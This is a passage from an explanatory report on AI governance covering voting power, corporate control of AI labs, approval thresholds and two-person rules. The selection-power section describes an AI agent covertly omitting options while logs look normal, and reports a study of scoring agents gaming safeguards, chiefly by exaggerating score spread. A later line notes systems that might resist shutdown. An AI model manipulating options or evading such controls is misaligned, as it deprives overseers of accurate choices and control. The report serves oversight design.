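The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, although some deciders nearly always vote together. It also does not measure the influence of whoever wrote the motion, who may hold much of the power.

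### Hidden aggregators

A *hidden aggregator* is an aggregator that does not appear in the vote count, such as the person who sets the order of votes. Suppose the authority, the doctors' board and the patients' council each have one vote and must choose among three winter plans.

| Body | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Pool beds in the city | Keep beds in the towns | Rent beds from a clinic |
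| Doctors' board | Keep beds in the towns | Rent beds from a clinic | Pool beds in the city |
| Patients' council | Rent beds from a clinic | Pool beds in the city | Keep beds in the towns |

By two votes to one, pooling beats keeping, keeping beats renting, and renting beats pooling. If the chair puts two plans to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the plan held back until last always wins. Each body has a third of the power by Banzhaf's measure, but a chair with no vote can choose the outcome. (Arrow's theorem extends this kind of difficulty to voting rules in general.)

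#### Whoever selects the options

An AI system that draws up the options can go further than the chair by leaving a plan out. This is part of what *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) calls selection power, which covers influence over what options exist, which ones people see and how the system presents them. The bed system might show a doctor three patients who could take the last bed and leave out a fourth. The doctor would still make every final choice, and the logs would look in order.

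The proposed remedy, designed for banking, takes selection away from the AI agent. A fixed program first draws up a deliberately long list of candidates. The agent may score them and argue for or against them, but it cannot remove any. Another program, the reducer, discards candidates that break hard rules or score too low, preserves some variety and draws the final few by a weighted lottery. The agent cannot see the random numbers before it scores. The system also requires arguments on both sides of each option and shuffles the order.

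De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the design on fifteen banking tasks with five kinds of attack by the scoring agent. Even with every safeguard on, attacks succeeded 45% of the time. Across all versions of the system, exaggerating the spread of the scores worked in 83% of attempts, while trying to influence the order of presentation never worked.

Selection also stayed concentrated. On a measure where 0 means that all candidates are equally likely to appear, the full system scored 0.81. Versions with one safeguard weakened or removed scored between 0.79 and 0.82, excluding two so strict that they blocked everything. A high score could reflect manipulation or good candidates appearing often, as they should, and the measure cannot distinguish between them. The experiment also never removed all the safeguards at once, so their combined effect is hard to judge. An auditor should examine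 the reducer most closely, because whoever writes its thresholds now holds much of the power that the agent lost.

#### The component that merges reports

Suppose three agents examine a case before any person sees it, reporting on clinical need, access and cost, and a program condenses their reports into a one-page summary for the doctors' board. If two agents disagree, the program determines whether the board hears about it. The auditor can test the summary's effect by giving half the board the full reports and the other half the summary, then comparing their decisions.

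The danger grows when the same program also checks the result. Mann (2026) warns in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* about a single algorithm that defines its own rules, applies them and judges whether the results are acceptable.

#### The vendor whose model everyone consults

If all five hospital bodies ask the same model for advice, the model's vendor has some influence over all five votes. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) measured how far a customer can shift a model's recommendations after the vendor has aligned it (trained it towards values the vendor chose).

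Park wrote twenty business dilemmas, each with one option that fits those values and another that serves a commercial aim. In one of them, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing or stop to find the cause. Park put each dilemma to a model fifty times in neutral terms, and fifty times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model that mostly chose the option fitting the values in neutral terms chose the commercial one more than half the time under pressure.

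A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed in 20 of 30 eligible cases before alignment and in 5 of 57 after it. GPT-5 mini reversed in 15 of 60 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. A case is eligible only if the model started on the first side, so the totals differ and the two Llama figures cover somewhat different sets of dilemmas.

Park also calculates how much a model's behaviour must move before it reverses. If it chooses the favoured option with probability *p*, which is at least one half, the minimum shift is

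−½ ln(4p(1 − p)).

This comes to 0.51 when *p* is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. A customer's instructions have more to overcome when the model's starting view is more settled.

Some of this resistance is welcome, since few patients would want a model that stops prioritising safety as soon as someone mentions shareholders. But it matters for the audit that the vendor set the limit and that the hospital cannot move it by rewording its questions. The limit also differs between vendors. In dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%. In a separate ranking task, alignment cut the share of answers in which Llama put shareholders first from 69% to 28%, and raised the share for customers from 8% to 42%. These are small models, now well behind the best, and Park kept the prompts simple, so the percentages may not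 apply to current systems. An auditor can repeat the test cheaply on whatever model the deciders use.

Such influence changes the voting power too. Suppose that in the earlier example, with votes of 50, 49 and 1, the patients' council always follows the vendor's model. The vendor and the council then form a block of 50, which can pass nothing without the authority but can also block anything the authority wants. The vendor's share of the power rises from 20% to 50%, though nobody has changed the voting rules. (A shared model can also lead all its users into the same error, which is a separate problem.)

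#### Whoever controls updates

An update can make the whole audit out of date. It also raises the question of whether the company that provides the model or the organisation that deploys it has final authority. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, divides that authority between them. The provider usually knows most about what a new model can do and should decide whether it is safe to release. The deployer knows the local circumstances and answers for the consequences, so it should decide whether a particular action goes ahead.

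Wang finds support for this division in official frameworks from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada. The EU framework leans most towards the provider, but even it gives the deployer its own duties to oversee and monitor the system and keep logs. The comparison rests on policy documents, some of them voluntary, so it is better evidence of what governments want than of who decides in practice.

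Neither kind of authority covers updates, because a new version changes the rankings without anyone having to approve a specific action. The doctors would still approve each recommendation, and might notice the change only if someone ran both versions on the same patients. To keep final authority, the hospital needs the right to refuse an update and the means to keep the old version running.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the blockchain

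On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board seemed to have the final say on who ran the company, since OpenAI was a non-profit with a commercial subsidiary and its directors did not answer to shareholders. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

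An auditor who counted only board votes would have concluded that Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had no power. The auditor would have learned more by asking who could reverse the board's decision, because OpenAI could not run without its staff, and the staff had somewhere else to go. The employees did act as a check on the board, but many also stood to gain from a planned sale of shares.

OpenAI has since changed its structure under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A safety committee at the non-profit can halt the release of a model. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement because its structure made it harder to sell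 shares to the public. An audit of OpenAI should therefore include any decision to change the agreement.

Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, divides its formal powers between two groups. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, which lets them elect the other three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that filling one of the Trust's four seats requires a further approval, and that the existing trustees appoint new trustees.

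The shares sold to the public belong to a class that has the other 49.9% of the general vote, but their Banzhaf index is zero. Anthropic concedes in its filing, quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". Four of the seven founders are enough to direct the special share. If no majority agrees, its votes follow the split among the ordinary shares, so public shareholders can influence the result only when the founders are deadlocked. The special share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

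The Trust has less control than its majority of seats suggests. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence what Anthropic trains and deploys mainly by choosing directors, who supervise the executives.

A vacancy can weaken the Trust further. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in October 2026, before the flotation, and the chief executive could break ties. If the three directors chosen by the Trust had voted against the other three, the chief executive's side would have won. The tie-break works like a second vote, and counting the groups gives the chief executive 33% of the power and each of the other five directors 13%. On a full board of seven, each director would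 have 14%.

It also matters who can overrule the Trust. Before the flotation, a supermajority of investors could end it, as Fortune reported. The rules for doing so are presumably in the trust agreement, which, as loops notes, is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust together. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock that lets employees vote only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust's protection depends on employees' willingness to oppose the founders, who include the company's chief executive and its president. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him.

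Power can also come through contracts. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has a vote on general matters. Zinner points out that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. There is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to put pressure on the company, but step four of the audit should include these rights.

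A few people can also control blockchain organisations, which were meant to prevent this. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, people who hold its tokens vote on proposals, usually with one vote per token, and software carries out the result. In 2022 the analytics company Chainalysis looked at ten large DAOs and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. Holdings change, so an auditor should count them again, but power can still become concentrated because anyone can buy more votes.

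Sometimes borrowing votes is enough to take control. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to gain more than two thirds of the votes in a lending project called Beanstalk, and passed a proposal that drained its funds. The attacker repaid the loan in the same transaction. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, even though its software had counted every vote correctly.

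### A public checklist

Any organisation that builds or uses advanced AI could answer the three questions in *Who Can Say No?* to turn the findings of an audit into public commitments.

1. Which people inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do once AI is producing new AI too quickly for people to review?

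Rosenbacke and colleagues require every answer to contain four items:

- a named person with the authority to decide;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or else an admission that nobody has.

For example, the hospital might answer the first question by naming the chair of the doctors' board, who has had the power to suspend the bed system since 1 March and is accountable for letting it run. It might also report that doctors challenged 40 of the authority's decisions about the system last year, that the authority changed 11 of them, and that in June the outside auditor watched a test shutdown, which took six minutes. A statement that the hospital "maintains robust human oversight" would contain none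 of this information.

On the second question, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor inside each leading AI company who can stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The company should not pay the supervisor directly or be able to dismiss them. On the third, they want each company to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule for which checks must finish before the next step. They do not treat any particular ratio of the two times as safe, because a review's length does not determine its quality.

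Nobody has yet shown that these measures work. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not establish this, and the independent body that would judge the answers does not exist. The fifty older mechanisms they cite in support, from football referees to quarantine, are mostly famous examples that lasted, so they are little help in judging how often similar rules failed and disappeared. The proposal also assumes that the technical means of stopping a system work, but a named person cannot stop a system that acts too fast or resists shutdown. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

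The fourth item also needs an addition. In November 2023, OpenAI's board could have cited its public dismissal of Sam Altman as a recent, dated use of its power, but others reversed the dismissal within five days. An auditor should therefore also ask whether the last refusal held and who could have overturned it.

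## Setting how many must agree to act and how few can stop

Once an audit has found who can approve or block a decision, someone has to choose how many of them must agree. A *threshold rule* lets an action go ahead only if at least *k* of *n* deciders consent. With five deciders, *k* can be anything from one, where any of them can act alone, to five, where each has a veto. Raising *k* blocks more bad actions but also more good ones.

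### What each threshold costs in errors

Suppose that each of five approvers wrongly approves 10% of bad proposals and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones, and that they err independently. (Shared errors change the figures below, and usually make the smallest ones much larger.) If *e* is the individual error rate, the chance that exactly *j* of *n* approvers are wrong is

C(n, j) × eʲ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

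where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. A bad proposal passes if at least *k* approvers are wrong about it, so its chance of passing is the sum of these terms from *j* = *k* to *n*. A good proposal fails if at least *n* − *k* + 1 approvers wrongly refuse it.

| Approvals needed | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
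| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five approvers to agree makes each kind of error less than a tenth as common as with a single approver. Requiring all five to agree stops almost every bad proposal, but also stops two in five good ones.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common bad proposals are. If good and bad proposals were equally common, moving from three approvals to four would add nine wrongful refusals for every wrongful approval it prevented, and moving from four to five would add 729. If one proposal in ten is bad, those ratios are nine times higher. A wrongful approval must then do more than 81 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal for four approvals to be better than three, and more than 6,561 times as much for five to be better than four. Wrongly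 approving the release of a dangerous model's weights might do that much more harm than a wrongful refusal, but few wrongful approvals in a hospital would.

These figures also assume that everyone is honest. If a hostile party controls *f* of the *n* deciders, it can't force a proposal through alone if *k* is greater than *f*, and it can't block one alone if *k* is at most *n* − *f*. With five deciders, two of them hostile, only a threshold of three meets both conditions. Even one decider who refuses everything raises the share of good proposals that fail from 0.9% to 5.2% under three-of-five, and to 100% under unanimity.

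### The unilateralist's curse

Letting anyone act alone can be unsafe even when everyone has good intentions. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate that the more people who can each take a step alone, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge it and go ahead.

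In their model, each of *N* people estimates the value of a project to everyone and acts if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value *V* plus an independent random error. If F gives the probability that an error falls below a given size, the chance that somebody launches a harmful project is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

With a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, this chance is 16% for one person, about 50% for four and 58% for five. The most optimistic person decides for the group, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. If the same five people decided by majority vote, the chance would fall to 3%.

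People can sometimes agree to such a procedure without a law. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. But someone has to decide who votes. A vote among those able to launch a project leaves out people who never acquired the means because they thought the project harmful. At an AI company, such a vote might exclude researchers who declined to work on a system because they thought it dangerous.

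*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the curse depends on people acting on their own estimates without considering what the others' inaction implies. Someone deciding whether to publish a risky paper changes the outcome only if nobody else publishes it, and the others' silence is evidence against publishing. Suppose fifteen potential authors are each right 75% of the time and consider publishing a harmful paper as bad as withholding a beneficial one. In one equilibrium, an author who privately favours publication publishes only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then appears 43% of the time, compared with 99% if each author acts on their own estimate alone and 2% if they take a majority vote.

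The same reasoning weakens unanimity. An approver with a veto may think a refusal matters only if the other four have approved. If all five are 90% accurate and half of all proposals are bad, four favourable judgements against one doubt make the odds 729 to 1 that the proposal is good, so the doubter signs. When every doubter does this, the wrongful approval rate rises above 0.001%. The post cites a jury study by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) in which individuals responded to such considerations under a unanimity rule. A designer can reduce the problem by asking each approver to certify something the others can't check, such as the auditor's test results or the doctors' view of clinical need.

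Deferring to the group can also suppress useful dissent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and a vote among the officials with access to them would probably have kept them secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends such lone action. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful cases better than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders. At an AI developer, one person should be able to report a concealed danger to a regulator or auditor without anyone else's agreement. Such a report lets others consider stopping the system and does not release anything they cannot take back.

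### Why starting and stopping need different thresholds

A veto produces the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If any one person can block a project, whoever is most pessimistic about it decides whether it goes ahead, and too many good projects are blocked. Letting a few people stop a system therefore makes sense only if wrongly stopping it does much less harm than wrongly starting it.

Starting an AI system often calls for more people to agree than stopping it does. Leaving a system off keeps things as they were, and people can usually restart one that has been paused, but a running system may do damage that nobody can repair. The first person to notice a fault may also be the only one who knows about it, so a rule requiring two people to stop the system would keep it running until that person had found and persuaded a second.

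High thresholds for starting also cause delays. If each of five approvers has an 80% chance of responding within an hour, the chance that all five do is only 33%, while the chance that at least three do is 94%. Deadlock can last much longer. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its resolutions. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to block new members from joining the UN. More recently, the United States has vetoed resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have vetoed resolutions on Syria. Governments usually justify such vetoes by appealing to the common good, so outsiders cannot tell from the stated reasons whether a government is acting on sincere judgement or self-interest. In the hospital, a vendor with a veto over the ranking rule could withhold its consent until the authority renewed its contract.

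Stopping a system can also be harmful. In June 2026 the American government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both for all its customers, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that access returned only after weeks of negotiations. Whatever the merits of the government's security concerns, its order was enough to stop the models, even for American customers. Users need a fallback before one party's power to stop a system becomes easy to use.

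### Who is responsible when several people decide

If five people approve a decision that leads to disaster, each can blame the other four. This objection to shared approval is especially serious for AI agents. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) give three reasons why nobody may answer for the harm that agents do: no single person controls every step that leads to it, the agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing law does not fit such failures.

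Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat responsibility as something a designer can build into a procedure. They call a decider responsible for a harm if, at some point before it happened, that decider could have prevented it whatever the others did. A procedure ensures *peer k-oversight* if every harmful outcome it can produce has at least *k* responsible deciders. Two-oversight protects against one rogue decider, and three-oversight protects against two who collude.

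The main example has six factories around three lakes. The factories take turns dumping one load of pollutant each. Factories 1 and 4 can use lake A or B, factories 2 and 5 can use B or C, and factories 3 and 6 can use A or C. Each lake therefore has four factories that can use it, and its fish die only if all four do.

If one AI agent controls every factory, it can always spread the loads evenly, so it is responsible whenever fish die. That is one-oversight. Now suppose that the company divides the work among three agents, which control factories 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6 respectively. After the first three loads there are two possibilities:

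- Each lake has one load. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can receive four loads and all the fish are safe.
- One lake has two loads. Its fish die only if both of the remaining factories that can reach it use it. Different agents control those two factories, and either agent could save the fish by choosing another lake.

Two agents are therefore responsible for every possible death. Two agents would also be enough to achieve this. If one controls the first three factories and the other the last three, each can put one load in every lake, so no lake gets more than three loads.

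Mohsen and Naumov prove that, in general, whenever some division of control ensures *k*-oversight, a division among just *k* agents does too. In their proof, they number each point in the procedure by how many mistakes must still happen before harm is certain. Points where harm is already unavoidable get 0. Points from which one move can lead to these get 1, as do any points from which every route leads to the set found so far. They repeat this step with the next number until they find no new points. A move can lower the number by at most one, and every decision point offers some move that does not lower it.

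If the procedure starts at a point numbered *k* or higher, the designer can give agent 1 control of every point numbered 1, agent 2 every point numbered 2, and so on up to *k*. Any route to harm must pass down through all these numbers, and each agent could have refused the move down from its own number. If the procedure starts at a point numbered below *k*, no division of control can ensure *k*-oversight. A computer can carry out this test in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a power of the procedure's size rather than exponentially.

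The test can also show that reassigning control will not help. In a smaller example with three factories, where two loads are enough to kill the fish in a lake, the starting point has the number 1, so two-oversight is impossible. The designer would have to change the procedure itself, for example by adding a step where someone could still cancel.

By this measure, if all five deciders must sign, all five are responsible for a bad approval, because each could have prevented it. If only three must sign, and the deciders vote in turn and the first three approve, none of those three could have prevented the result alone, because the last two might have supplied the missing vote. The three-of-five rule, which has balanced error rates, can therefore leave nobody responsible in this sense.

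So the objection applies to only some shared decisions, and a designer can find out which. One remedy is to require two people to each sign after the three-of-five vote, which makes both responsible for any bad approval. But if each signer also refuses 10% of good proposals, the share of good proposals rejected rises from 0.9% to about 20%.

A majority vote does not necessarily excuse everyone, however. Mohsen and Naumov describe three people who all vote, by secret ballot, to kill a cat. None could have saved it alone, but most people would blame all three. Another concept, *best-effort responsibility*, explains this blame, since each could have voted to spare the cat and did not. The concept works only for a single, simultaneous vote, so Mohsen and Naumov leave it out of their model of decisions taken in sequence. Responsibility for "seeing to" a harm falls instead on whoever removes the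 last chance of avoiding it, which in a sequence can be at most one decision-maker.

The model also leaves out what a decider knew and how long they had to act. An official who had half a second to stop an AI agent could count as responsible. So could the agent itself, though no court can punish it and no employer can dismiss it. Medsker and Virmani argue that whatever a system appears to decide, people set its permissions, trained it and deployed it. A designer who uses the model for AI agents should therefore assign a named person to each agent.

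Someone also has to be able to reconstruct what happened. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how well different systems can fill a six-part record that includes a decision's context, its logic and any human override. Programs that follow fixed rules fill five parts by design, while systems of AI agents fill none completely. These scores come from analysing the designs, not from testing working systems. Even a complete record cannot show whether a human reviewer thought about a case or simply clicked "approve".

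### Two-person rules in practice

The best-known two-person rule protects nuclear weapons. In the United States, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and a launch normally needs a second crew elsewhere to do the same. The rule governs how people handle and launch the weapons, but the authority to order their use remains with one person, the president.

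There is no known case of an unauthorised nuclear detonation. This is encouraging, but coded locks, guards and personnel screening also protect the weapons, and nobody knows how many attempts the two-person rule has prevented or deterred. Even if the yearly risk were nearly 5%, there would be a one in twenty chance of going sixty years without such a detonation. Serious mistakes have also happened under the rule. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without realising that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. Several people in turn had skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads.

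AI developers apply similar rules to model weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended in 2023 that nobody have standing access to the most critical systems. Anyone who needed access would give a business reason and ask a coworker to grant it for a limited time.

By May 2025 Anthropic had automated such a rule. An employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, state a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The main aim is to reduce the chance that an attacker who takes over one account can reach the weights.

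That is a narrower aim than stopping a determined insider. The security standard that this control helped to meet covered "basic insiders" but excluded sophisticated ones. Anthropic's policy history (2026) shows that a revision in the same month had widened the exclusion, which previously applied only to highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic also said that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. An auditor should ask for a list of these, because anyone who can use a bypass can act without the second person.

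OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists multi-party approval among its access controls for unreleased weights, along with encryption, monitoring and detailed logs. It does not specify who gives approval or how many approvals are needed. Commitments to protect weights are now common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in eleven developers' policies, but a company can make such a commitment without requiring two people to agree.

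There is little public evidence of how well these controls work. Both companies use outside audits and simulated attacks, and Anthropic reports that early audits produced important suggestions for improving its design. Such checks can show that a control exists and that staff follow it. Neither company's account of its controls covers how often the second person refuses a request or how many bad requests get through.

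Developers could test whether approvers judge requests independently by planting bogus ones. If two approvers each let through 10% of the bogus requests independently, only 1% would pass both. If the second approver signs 95% of whatever the first has approved, 9.5% would pass, and the second signature would add almost no protection.

Guarding the weights also leaves other routes to the model open. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at outside companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider's tip in April 2026. Nobody took any weights, so a two-person rule for weights could have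 worked perfectly without preventing the misuse.

### Thresholds for three hospital decisions

The hospital needs separate rules for suspending the bed system, restarting it and changing how it ranks patients. The error rates again assume that each body is independently wrong 10% of the time.

| Decision | Consent needed | Goes ahead when it should not | Fails when it should go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
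| Suspend the system for up to 12 hours | Any one of the five bodies | 41% | 0.001% |
| Restart it after a longer suspension | Three of the five bodies | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Change how it ranks patients | Authority, doctors' board and patients' council | 0.1% | 27% |

**Suspending the system.** One body should be enough to suspend the system, provided that a mistake causes little disruption. On these figures, requiring two looks better because it would cut wrongful suspensions from 41% to 8%, while necessary ones would fail only 0.05% of the time. But the figures assume that all five bodies are examining the same fault, and at three in the morning a doctor acting for the doctors' board may be the only person who has seen it. If each body wrongly suspends the system once every four years, staff will have to allocate beds by hand for about one extra shift a year.

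A second body's consent should be required to keep the system off for more than 12 hours or to suspend it again over the same fault. Otherwise one body could keep the system off indefinitely. Because any of the five could suspend the system, all would be responsible for a failure to do so, but each might wait for another to act. The hospital should therefore explicitly require the doctor on duty to suspend the system when a fault endangers patients.

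**Restarting it.** Once two bodies have extended a suspension, restarting too soon and waiting too long are both serious mistakes. The first exposes patients to the fault, and the second leaves tired staff to allocate beds by hand. Requiring three of the five bodies to agree to a restart treats the two risks equally. It also prevents the authority and the vendor, who may both want the system back quickly, from restarting it by themselves, and prevents any two bodies from keeping it off permanently. The five should vote simultaneously and publish each vote, so that everyone who supported a bad restart has to answer for it.

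The authority, the doctors' board and the patients' council should all have to agree before the ranking is changed, because a bad rule would affect many patients. Wrongly refusing a good rule usually does less harm, since the three bodies can amend the proposal and vote again while the old rule stays in force. Compared with requiring only two of the three to agree, unanimity adds nine wrongful refusals per hundred good proposals for every wrongful approval it prevents per hundred bad ones. That tradeoff is reasonable if bad proposals are fairly common or the harm from one is very large.

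The authority should certify cost, the doctors clinical need and the patients' council access, because each knows that part best. The vendor and the auditor can give evidence but should have no vote on the ranking, so that the vendor can't use a veto to bargain over its contract. Any of the three voting bodies could still block a change, so a body that refuses should have to state in writing what version it would accept. If the old rule proves dangerous while they negotiate, any one of them can suspend the system immediately.

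## Making the deciders independent of one another

The error rates for the hospital's five bodies are based on the assumption that each goes wrong independently. But if all five rely on the same patient records, one mistake in the records can mislead them all, and their votes will look like independent agreement. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several deciders go wrong together because they share a source of error.

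### What a shared error does to a vote

Suppose again that five approvers each wrongly approve 10% of bad proposals, but that 30% of these mistakes come from one shared source. The source then misleads all five on 3% of bad proposals. On the other 97% they err independently, at a rate *q* that keeps each approver's total at 10%:

0.03 + 0.97*q* = 0.10, so *q* is about 7.2%.

The chance that a bad proposal passes is 3%, plus 97% of the chance that at least *k* of the five deciders err when each has an error rate of *q*. If wrongful refusals follow the same pattern, the thresholds perform as follows.

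| Approvals needed | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 33% | 3.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 3.0% | 33% |

When errors were independent, a three-of-five majority passed about 0.9% of bad proposals and unanimity passed 0.001%. The shared source of error raises these figures to 3.3% and 3%, so unanimity stops barely more bad proposals than a simple majority but rejects ten times as many good ones. Adding approvers also helps little. A majority of nine would still pass 3.0% of bad proposals, whereas halving the shared part of the errors would reduce the rate for a majority of five to 2.1%.

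Shared errors can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a split one. If good and bad proposals are equally common, five approvals out of five make the odds about 22 to 1 that a proposal is good. Four approvals and one refusal make them about 2,100 to 1, because the refusal shows that the shared source has not misled everyone. The model exaggerates this effect, since its shared source misleads either everybody or nobody. But *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality whenever errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

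### The effective number of deciders

A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts a group of correlated deciders into an equivalent number of independent ones. If *n* deciders have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of one decider. For *m* independent deciders it would be 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

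*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five deciders with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent deciders. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation even a thousand deciders would count as fewer than two.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, and it measures only how well averaging cancels errors. It can therefore overstate the independence of a group in which a rare failure affects every member. In the example with the shared source, the correlation between any two approvers is about 0.28, so the five count as 2.4 independent approvers. Two independent approvers who both had to agree would pass only 1% of bad proposals, but these five pass 3% even when all of them must agree. The effective number is useful for comparing groups, but a designer should not use it as the number of people in a threshold table.

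### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the finished versions vote on each output. Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of this idea in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

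Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If program *i* fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail on the same test is

1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the chance that none fails, found by multiplying all the terms (1 − pᵢ), and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. This predicts about 126 joint failures in a million tests. There were 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

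The students made some of the same mistakes even though they studied at different universities. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same parts.

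The experiment covered a single small problem, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton in which several versions could still bring useful gains despite their dependence. AI has since made extra versions easier to produce, but they are still not independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Campos (2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Versions from the same model were highly similar, and mixing models helped only partly.

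### Language models that miss the same questions

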